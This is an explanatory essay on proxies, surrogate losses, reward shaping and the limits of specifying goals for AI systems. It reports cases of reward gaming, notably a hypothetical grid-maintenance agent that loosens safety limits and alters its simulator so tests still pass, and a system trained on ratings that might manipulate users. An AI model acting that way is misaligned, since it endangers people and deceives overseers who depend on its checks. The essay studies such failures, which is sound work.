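# Why some real-world goals cannot be optimised directly, and what is used instead

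## What does it take to optimise a goal directly?

In machine learning, an automatic procedure works out the details of a computer program that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. The developer supplies examples or a scoring rule, and the procedure searches for a program that fits the examples or scores well. Spam filters, credit scores, game-playing programs and chatbots are built this way.

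Optimisation depends on a score, and many of the things people want are hard to score, such as a fair hiring decision, sound advice, or software that will still be easy to maintain in five years. A system's *real goal* is what the people building or using it want from it, whether or not anyone can state it exactly. When the real goal has no usable score, developers train on something that has one and hope that the two stay close.

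### How training works

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the model scores well. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Pedro Domingos splits every learning method into three parts: a representation, which fixes the range of programs the method can produce; an evaluation function, which scores each program; and an optimisation method, which searches for one with a high score. The evaluation function is also called the *objective*, the mathematical quantity that training raises or lowers.

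A spam filter shows the loop at its simplest. Each training example is an email together with a *label*, a recorded judgement of the right answer, here "spam" or "not spam". For each email the filter computes a probability that the message is spam. A common objective takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label and averages this over all the emails, so that lower is better. A spam message at probability 0.60 contributes 0.51 to the average; at 0.61 it contributes 0.49. For every weight, calculus then supplies a slope, meaning how fast the average would change if that weight alone went up a little, and the training program applies one rule to all of them:

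new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Then it repeats this with the next batch of emails, often a very large number of times. This process is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the full list of slopes. Because the filter will be used on future email, developers hold back some labelled messages from training and check the finished filter on those.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the loop in stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, the usual objective is to predict each next word, so the text itself supplies the labels. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it on a smaller set of chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model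 makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward (a number for how good it was), and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between outputs or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The term *training signal* covers labels, scores and rewards, which all do the same job.

### Four requirements

To optimise a goal directly is to make the real goal itself the objective. Four things have to be in place:

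- a criterion that someone can state exactly enough to apply to a case without further judgement;
- the value of that criterion on enough cases to learn from;
- a judge, whether a person or a program, able to supply those values;
- a search method that can follow the values towards better ones.

The board game Go meets all of these requirements. The rules define a win, a program can apply them to any finished game, and the model can play as many games as computing power allows. Reinforcement learning can then learn from wins and losses alone, by making the sequences of moves that won more likely.

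The number of cases needed depends on the task and is often large. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, needed tens of millions of examples. A program generated the labels at almost no cost, but paying an expert to supply them would have been prohibitively expensive.

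Even when everything else is in order, a search method can fail because every attempt gets the same score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and three pass the tests. Reinforcement learning makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, the scores give it no direction to move in. Practitioners therefore routinely discard tasks that a model always passes or always fails, according to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), and the signal is strongest at pass rates somewhere in between.

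The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task trainable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and they rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, asks how far an AI system can practise a task. To practise, the system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each.

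Wei goes further and proposes a law that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed. But Wei also observes that it is hard for a benchmark to become popular without a quick, agreed way to check answers, so almost all of these benchmarks test checkable tasks. I think this is good evidence that checks make progress fast, but very little evidence about how well training works without them.

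### Where the training signal comes from

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by what is able to produce the training signal. Their division has three classes, with an example of each for supervised learning and for reinforcement learning:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
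| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal exists when a program can evaluate the goal or generate examples of correct behaviour. A human signal comes from a person who demonstrates the task, for example by labelling an image or steering a robot remotely, or who judges attempts. Developers can then fit a reward function to those judgements. Some tasks are beyond human scale, meaning that a single person can neither do them nor take in enough of what the system observes to judge the result. The paper's examples include economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network. Someone could eventually judge an economic policy by looking at growth over several years, but learning from such a delayed signal is very slow.

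In 2018 reinforcement learning from a human signal was only beginning, and no general method existed for the right-hand column. Training on human feedback has since become a prominent part of post-training. The columns do not sort tasks by difficulty, so playing Go better than any human still belongs on the left. Tasks can also move between columns. Part of "advancing the scientific frontier" now has an algorithmic signal, because a program can check a formal proof of a precisely stated theorem. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that score and goal can coincide in this case.

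Driving belongs in the middle column because a passenger can judge whether a drive was good or frightening, but nobody knows how to write a criterion that fully expresses "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula.

### Hiring and coding

Most real goals have some parts that meet the four requirements and some that do not. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of an algorithm that makes hiring decisions. It should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, but typically nobody can optimise ethics and legality directly. An employer has records of how past recruits performed, so a model can learn to predict applicants' productivity. No agreed formula turns the ethics of a hiring decision into a number, and courts rule on the legality of few decisions, long after they are made. A model trained on productivity alone can therefore get the same score whether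 it works lawfully or marks down women who might take maternity leave. The employer could add a penalty for, say, unequal selection rates between groups, but that penalty would only be a proxy for ethics and legality.

In software, much more of the goal can be checked. For example, a coding assistant is an AI system that reads a description of a bug or a wanted feature and then edits a project's files by itself. In open-source projects, outsiders can propose changes, and the maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official code. The assistant's real goal is to make a change that the maintainers will be glad they kept.

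An algorithm can check part of that goal, since many projects come with tests, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Such checks can reliably expose some bad solutions but cannot certify good ones, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this limit. Maintainers want more than working code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that its authors built for the company Cognition with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The benchmark grades whether a change breaks anything elsewhere, follows the project's formatting rules, includes meaningful tests, leaves unrelated files alone and is readable for the people who will work on it next.

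In one of the benchmark's tasks, the assistant must write a function, LOG_WARNING, that puts "warning:" in front of a message and sends it to the program's error output, and must use this function for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, consistently put only the first line through it and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Both versions print the same text, so a test of what the program prints would give the same result for both. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, the model's version will split each of these longer warnings in two. Under the benchmark's rules, this is grounds for refusing the change.

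Asking the maintainers does not produce a clean score either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed a batch of proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) without knowing who or what had written them. The batch included human-written changes that the projects had merged into "main", the official version, years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. They also rated them, on average, about 90% of the way to something they would merge, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches. The reviewers lacked their usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

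"Glad to have kept" also depends on what happens later. An obvious measure is how long the new lines survive without anyone editing them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects. It compared AI-written with human-written code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and whether to count single lines or whole changes. For assistants that work under a developer's supervision, the AI code stayed unedited for longer whichever choices were made, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, an assistant that works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. When the analyses treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 showed that people edited its code sooner than human code. When they allowed for the fact that lines in one project tend to change together,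 only 3 did. Survival is only a rough measure of whether people are glad they kept the code, since they edit useful code to extend it and sometimes leave bad code alone because they are afraid to touch it.

### Proxies

A *proxy* is an objective or measurement that developers use in place of a real goal they cannot use directly. For example, passing the tests is a proxy for a code change being worth keeping. Domingos notes that in one sense every learning objective is a proxy, because the aim is to perform well on future cases and training has only past ones.

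Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that a proxy consists of a scoring formula and a dataset, either of which can be at fault. A cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields may come to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand, even with the right formula. Their other example is a self-driving model that learns by imitating human drivers. It can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving a little better while responding worse to a rare hazard, because the hazard hardly affects the average.

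Many proxies are short-term measures that correlate with a long-term aim. Christiano and colleagues mention users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. Training a system hard on these ratings might lead it to manipulate people into giving high ones. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

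The kind of proxy that developers need depends on which requirement is missing. Sometimes only the search method fails. A spam filter's wrong answers are easy to define and count, but a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The next section covers goals of that sort, and the one after it covers goals that lack a criterion, such as ethics in hiring or readability in code. Then come goals that people can state but cannot collect enough labels for. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a population. After that come tasks without a competent judge, such as designing the transit system or securing a large network.

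## When is a goal measurable but too hard to compute with?

Some goals are precisely defined and have labelled data, but no efficient method can optimise them. The standard example is minimising the number of mistakes a classifier, such as a spam filter, makes.

### Why developers do not train on the error count

A two-way classifier computes a score f(x) for each input x and answers +1 ("spam") if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The true label y is also +1 or −1. The margin m = y × f(x) is positive when the answer is right. The *zero-one loss* is 1 when m is zero or negative and 0 when m is positive, so its average over the examples is the error rate.

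As with the spam filter, a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. The derivative of the error rate is therefore zero wherever it exists, so methods that follow the gradient cannot reduce the error rate, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out.

A program could instead try every way of dividing the examples. This would take far too long even for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. With ten features, such a classifier can divide a million examples in more than 10^50 ways.

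Cleverer searches also have limits. If some linear classifier gets every example right, linear programming finds one quickly. Real data rarely allow this, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors is then NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result. Even if a rule of the form "spam if it contains A and B but not C", which is itself a linear classifier, gets 99% of the examples right, finding any linear classifier that gets 51% right is NP-hard. Always giving the more common answer gets at least 50%.

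That theorem covers only programs that must output a linear classifier. For programs that may output anything, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that the evidence of hardness rests on assumptions from cryptography and related fields. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) uses one of these, that no fast algorithm can tell certain noisy linear equations from random numbers. Under this assumption, even when inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of features d can handle arbitrary labels and guarantee an error rate within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best linear classifier's, for any c above zero. This margin shrinks very slowly as d grows, so the theorem rules out fairly modest precision.

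Algorithms exist if the developer accepts a fixed excess error α and the inputs follow a bell curve. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) gives the known running time as roughly d raised to a power proportional to 1/α². Reducing the excess error from 10 percentage points to 1 multiplies that exponent by about a hundred. This means that nobody can offer a fast method guaranteed to work on every dataset, though it doesn't prove that an ordinary spam dataset is hard.

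### Surrogate losses

Developers get round the problem with a *surrogate loss*, an easily minimised function that they use in place of the error count. The two best-known are:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−m))

The spam filter in the previous section minimises logistic loss, written there as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

| Margin m | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
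| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| −10 | 1 | 11 | 10.00 |

Both surrogates slope downwards wherever an answer is wrong, so there is always a direction to move in. Both are also convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. For a linear classifier, this means that any point where gradient descent comes to rest is a lowest point. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, although the surrogate still provides a slope to follow.

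The weights with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the weights with the fewest errors. If 70% of emails of a certain kind are spam, the best answer for that kind is "spam". For a score s between −1 and 1, where a positive score means spam, the average hinge loss is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 + s), or 1 − 0.4s. This is lowest at s = 1, which has the right sign. A surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if minimising it gives the right sign for every probability except exactly one half.

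Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. Hinge loss (slope −1) and logistic loss (slope −1/2) both qualify. They also proved how much a calibrated loss guarantees. For every classifier f,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ S(f) − S*

Here R(f) is the error rate of f and S(f) is its average surrogate loss, while R* and S* are the lowest values that any function could reach. The function ψ depends on the surrogate, and if the surrogate is calibrated, ψ(θ) is zero only when θ is zero. As the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the error rate therefore does too. For hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so a classifier within 0.02 of the lowest possible hinge loss is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate. For squared hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ², so a classifier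 within 0.02 of the lowest possible loss could have an error rate up to about 14 percentage points above the lowest possible.

### When calibration does not help

The catch is in "any function at all". A developer searches a limited class of models, and the best function may lie outside it.

Consider ten examples with a single feature x. Nine sit at x = 1 with the label +1, and one sits at x = 10 with the label −1. The model is f(x) = wx, with one weight to choose. Any positive w gets the first nine right and the last one wrong. For w between −0.1 and 1, the total hinge loss is

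9(1 − w) + (1 + 10w) = 10 + w

which falls as w falls. Below −0.1 the example at x = 10 contributes nothing more and the total rises again, so the minimum is at w = −0.1. There the nine examples at x = 1 all get a score of −0.1, and the classifier is wrong on nine out of ten.

Other calibrated convex surrogates do no better, because they too have their minimum at a negative w. At w = 0 every margin is zero, so each example affects the slope in proportion to its x. The nine ordinary examples contribute 9 in one direction, and the distant one contributes 10 in the other.

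The theorem still holds here, but it is no use. Some function classifies all ten examples correctly with zero hinge loss, so R* and S* are both zero. The trained classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.99 and an error rate of 0.90, which is within the bound. Adding a constant to the model, f(x) = wx + b, fixes this because w = −2/9 and b = 11/9 give zero hinge loss and no errors.

Adding a constant term to the model does not always help. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a one-dimensional example in which the model has a constant term. Nearly all the points lie close to zero, on the correct side, and a few mislabelled ones lie further out. A linear rule can be wrong on 1% of the points while the minimiser of any calibrated convex loss is wrong on the other 99%.

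Their paper also shows when hinge loss is safe. Suppose the inputs are scaled to length at most 1, and some linear classifier puts all but a fraction ν of the examples on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of at least M. Minimising hinge loss, with the size of the weights capped at 1/M, then gives an error rate of at most (1/M + 1)ν. With M = 0.1 and ν = 1%, that is 11%. No convex loss can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of about two. The ten examples above, once rescaled, have M = 0.1 and ν = 10%, so the bound is 110% and gives no useful guarantee.

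Convex losses are vulnerable to mislabelled points far from the centre, because the penalty for a single mistake has no upper limit. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) uses an S-shaped loss that never exceeds 1 per example. The paper proves that, for a broad family of input distributions, gradient descent on this loss gets within a constant factor of the best linear classifier's error. It also proves that no convex loss can match this, even on bell-curve inputs, if someone flips the labels of points far from the centre.

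With the S-shaped loss 1/(1 + e^m), gradient descent can get stuck. On the ten examples, the total loss falls towards 1 as w grows, so the right answer is a large positive w. But at w = 0, where the total is 5, the loss slopes down in the other direction, into a shallow dip near w = −0.07 where the total is 4.99. Gradient descent from zero in small steps ends up there and gets nine of the ten examples wrong. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs are spread out reasonably evenly, which these ten are not.

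### Rare rewards

In reinforcement learning, the reward can match the goal exactly but come so rarely that the learner almost never receives it. Developers often use reward shaping to address this, which means adding rewards for progress towards the goal.

The extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to prevent this. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal a few moves away. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining a point on every round trip without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 when they rewarded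 a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, at most 1, is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Moving forward earns an extra 3 and moving back costs an extra 3, so a round trip gains nothing from shaping.

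The general proof works because the intermediate terms cancel. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a path from A to B to C are Φ(B) − Φ(A) and Φ(C) − Φ(B), which add up to Φ(C) − Φ(A). Every route from a given start to a given finish therefore gets the same bonus, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. The same cancellation works with discounting. It applies to every policy (a rule for choosing actions), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, which matters because training seldom finds the exact best policy.

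Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make the best policy worse in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem guarantees that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that learning is fast. To speed up learning, the potential should be close to the true value of each state, meaning the total reward the best policy would collect from there. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid, losing 1 point per step and moving in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the reward still to come, and potentials of this sort cut learning time substantially. Robot designers often have to tune their extra rewards by hand, and Jeon, Heim and colleagues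 warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naive ones can conflict with the behaviour the designers want.

All of this assumes the original reward is correct. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward, and no such theorem covers a reward model trained on human judgements.

### Other sources of error

A trained model can also fall short for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard division of the gap between a model's value on its own objective and the best possible value:

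- *Approximation error* arises because the best function lies outside the class of models that the developer searches.
- *Estimation error* arises because training uses a finite sample instead of all the cases that the model will meet.
- *Optimisation error* arises because the search stops before it reaches the lowest point.

A larger model reduces approximation error, more data reduces estimation error, and longer training reduces optimisation error. Using a proxy adds a separate error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note can remain even when estimation and optimisation error are both zero.

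The error in the ten-example case can be separated exactly. Suppose these examples are all the cases there will ever be, so there is no estimation error, and the minimum calculated above is the true one, so there is no optimisation error. The best function makes no mistakes and the best model of the form wx gets one in ten wrong, so the approximation error is 0.1. The trained model gets nine in ten wrong, and the remaining 0.8 comes entirely from minimising hinge loss instead of the number of errors.

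### Measuring the real goal afterwards

Developers need a surrogate loss or a shaped reward only during training. Afterwards, they can measure the real goal directly. If a spam filter gets 50 of 1,000 labelled messages it wasn't trained on wrong, its estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. In the ten-example case, counting the errors would show that nine answers were wrong, and reversing every answer would leave one error.

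Racca and colleagues' algorithm fits several candidates by minimising a convex surrogate, then strongly favours whichever makes the fewest mistakes on held-out examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer can make a similar check by switching off the extra rewards and recording how often the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that rides a bicycle in circles without getting there scores zero.

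A robotics researcher describes on the blog Caches to Caches how their team trained a classifier to predict dead ends, so that a robot could find its way through an unfamiliar building. The loss treated both kinds of mistake alike, although ignoring the only corridor to the destination wastes far more time than exploring an office by mistake. The team saw immediately that something was wrong, changed the loss to reflect this difference, and got a system that worked well. The employer in the hiring example could not do the same, because there is no agreed measure of ethics to apply to the finished model.

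## When can a goal not be written down?

The employer in the hiring example lacks a *specification* of ethical hiring, meaning a statement of the goal exact enough to apply to a case without further judgement. People who say such a goal "cannot be written down" may mean one of three things. The list of requirements may have no end. The goal may be clear but not fit the form that reinforcement learning normally accepts, a number for each step. Or a safe description may take more information than any designer could supply. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and none of them covers the case where people want different things.

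### Lists that nobody can finish

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer who combines sensor readings to locate a missile is uncertain where it is, but can calculate how uncertain. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, which biases the result by an unquantified amount. The spam filter can have both problems. Its error rate of 5%, give or take 1.4 points, is uncertain, and more test messages would narrow the range. But if the objective counts a lost hospital appointment and a lost newsletter as one mistake each, it leaves out the difference in harm, and counting more messages the same way will not reveal the omission.

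They describe five kinds of case in which a problem statement is incomplete:

| Kind of case | Example | What the objective leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific understanding | A researcher uses a model to gain knowledge | Any full statement of what knowledge is |
| Safety | A semi-autonomous car | Some of the situations in which it could fail |
| Ethics | Fair loan approval | Part of what fairness means, and biases nobody thought of |
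| Mismatched objectives | A clinical system that controls cholesterol | Whether patients will keep to the treatment |
| Multi-objective trade-offs | Privacy against accurate prediction | How much of one to give up for the other |

Only the car and, in part, the loans involve an endless list. An engineer can repair the cholesterol objective by adding a term for adherence, once someone thinks of it. Privacy and accuracy can both be defined exactly, but the rate for trading one against the other is missing, and it may have to change from case to case. Unsuspected biases are harder, because people notice them only afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language software, which picked up gender bias from their training text without anyone intending it.

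An unfinished list does not always matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose explanations of a model's decisions as one way to make gaps visible, but they exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences and those that have proved reliable over long use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues more generally that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. A spam filter's objective omits almost everything people care about, but this does little harm because the filter can only move messages between folders. A coding assistant that can edit any file and run any command has many more ways to cause damage when its objective omits something.

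### Goals that no reward can express

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the current state, the action taken there and perhaps the next state, not on how the learner got there. Researchers call this a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. For each kind of description, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

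One of their examples has just two states with two actions in each. Picture a cleaning robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, whatever it does in them. In each room it uses either product 1 or product 2. The designer wants a different product in each room and does not mind which goes where. Write V(i, j) for the total reward that the robot collects if it always uses product i in the kitchen and product j in the hall. Since the robot visits both rooms in any case, the total splits into one term per room:

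V(i, j) = K(i) + H(j)

Adding up the two policies that the designer accepts gives

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = K(1) + H(2) + K(2) + H(1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

Suppose the designer finds rewards that give both accepted policies the highest total of any policy, say 10. The left side is then 20, so the two unwanted policies also add up to 20. Neither can score above 10, so each scores exactly 10. Any reward that makes both accepted policies best therefore makes the unwanted ones equally good. Discounting later rewards changes the size of the terms, but the two sides remain equal.

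The learner receives a reward for each room separately, but the goal depends on the relation between the rooms. Similarly, such rewards cannot express the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because a step upwards from a given square earns the same reward whichever way the learner was moving before.

The designer can fix the robot's task by adding to the state a record of the last product used and rewarding a change of product. This does not scale to goals that depend on a long past, because the number of possible histories grows very fast with their length. Abel and colleagues also proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward, even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state.

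It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Abel and colleagues studied environments with a handful of states and actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random tasks in tiny environments are a poor guide to the tasks people care about. If the designer knows the environment exactly, an efficient algorithm can decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so. A designer who does not know the environment may have no reward to rely on, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

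If a task is defined as one desired policy, a reward can express it, at least if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action that policy would take and 0 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is what training was supposed to find. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore require the reward to rank all policies as the designer would, since training seldom finds the best one.

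By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. An employer may want to put the law first and compare productivity only between equally lawful policies. A weighted sum cannot express this, because a large enough gain in productivity outweighs a small enough breach, whatever weight the law gets. A Markov reward also cannot express most forms of caution about risk. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but a learner that maximises average reward takes the gamble, which averages 5.5. The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" typically cannot be expressed either, because it concerns what the agent could do, not what it does.

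Each of these goals can be stated in a sentence, and Skalse and Abate outline special learning methods for some of them. The proofs show the limits of only one notation, the single Markov reward.

A goal that can be written down exactly may still be impossible to check in every case. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers the rule that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which he pictures as opening a safe. He proves that no checking procedure can certify every program that obeys this short, exact rule. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is true. His simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are deliberately constructed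 and not typical.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats specification as a problem of communication. A designer has a true reward function r\*, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, which for an AI system that maintains software includes every future request, piece of data and test log. The designer cannot state r\* exactly, so they supply a proxy r̂ before knowing what the environment will make possible. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy that maximises the proxy.

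Their question is how many bits of information about r\* the proxy must carry for the result to be acceptable. The measure is mutual information, written I(r\*; r̂), which is how much knowing one of two things reveals about the other. If the designer sends a message of fixed length and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must be at least this long. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(T ‖ B)

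- T is the safety threshold. An average true reward below T counts as a catastrophe.
- B is a baseline. Suppose an agent competently maximises a reward function that carries no information about the designer's wishes or the environment. B is the average true reward under the best such function, plus half the standard deviation.
- p measures attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. The largest such average is p.
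- KL(T ‖ B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)). It is zero when T equals B and grows as they move apart.

The threshold must also be no higher than the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as an untrained network that produces random actions. The paper describes such a policy as useless but mostly harmless, because the catastrophes it considers result from competent behaviour.

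With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the divergence is 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

The paper explains the division with a simplified case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first in about half the groups. If only one outcome in a hundred is good, this takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and nothing learned about one group helps with another.

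As text, the 2.3 million bits in the worked case come to about 290 kilobytes, roughly a 50,000-word book, which a person could write. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one, and it grows slowly as they become rarer. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the total only from 2.3 to 9 million bits. At a threshold of 0.5, a divergence of one terabyte would need a baseline of about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Good outcomes might be that rare if the count includes every conceivable string of log entries, most of them gibberish, but this is a strong assumption.

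In the paper's example of a catastrophe, an agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid both tricks once someone spots them, but cannot list every such trick in advance.

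#### Are outcomes really independent?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a two-hour blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a three-hour blackout. Human preferences are related across outcomes, and a single rule like "no blackouts" covers a huge number of them.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p now measures how reliably an agent can reach some outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p can be as small as before. If actions have fixed results, and the outcomes in a cell are always either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

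The bound depends heavily on that second condition. Suppose instead that a cell holds a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. "The lights stay on and nobody touches the safety limits" covers many combinations of weather and demand, and some of them are surely attainable in most environments, so it seems closer to the 3.7-bit case.

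However, the outcomes in a cell that broad will not all be equally good. In some, the agent kept the lights on by refusing to connect a new hospital. Dividing the cell until everything in it is equally good makes each piece harder to reach, which pushes the bound up again. The bound in practice therefore depends on how finely a designer has to divide outcomes before the differences stop mattering, which the theorem does not specify. The paper describes perfect generalisation within cells as unlikely ever to hold exactly, and leaves other forms for future work.

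Both theorems also assume that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and that the agent maximises it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues expect that feedback while the agent works would make the designer's task easier, and they prove in a third theorem that an agent prevented from optimising fully can do well even with a crude proxy. They also note that current systems typically stop training early and then run with fixed weights, so they do not explicitly maximise a reward while in use.

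### Whose goal counts

So far there has been one designer with one set of wishes. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, brings in several parties, some human and some AI. There are N of them and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The parties start with different beliefs and information, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective lie within ε of one another. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

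M × N² × log(1/ε)

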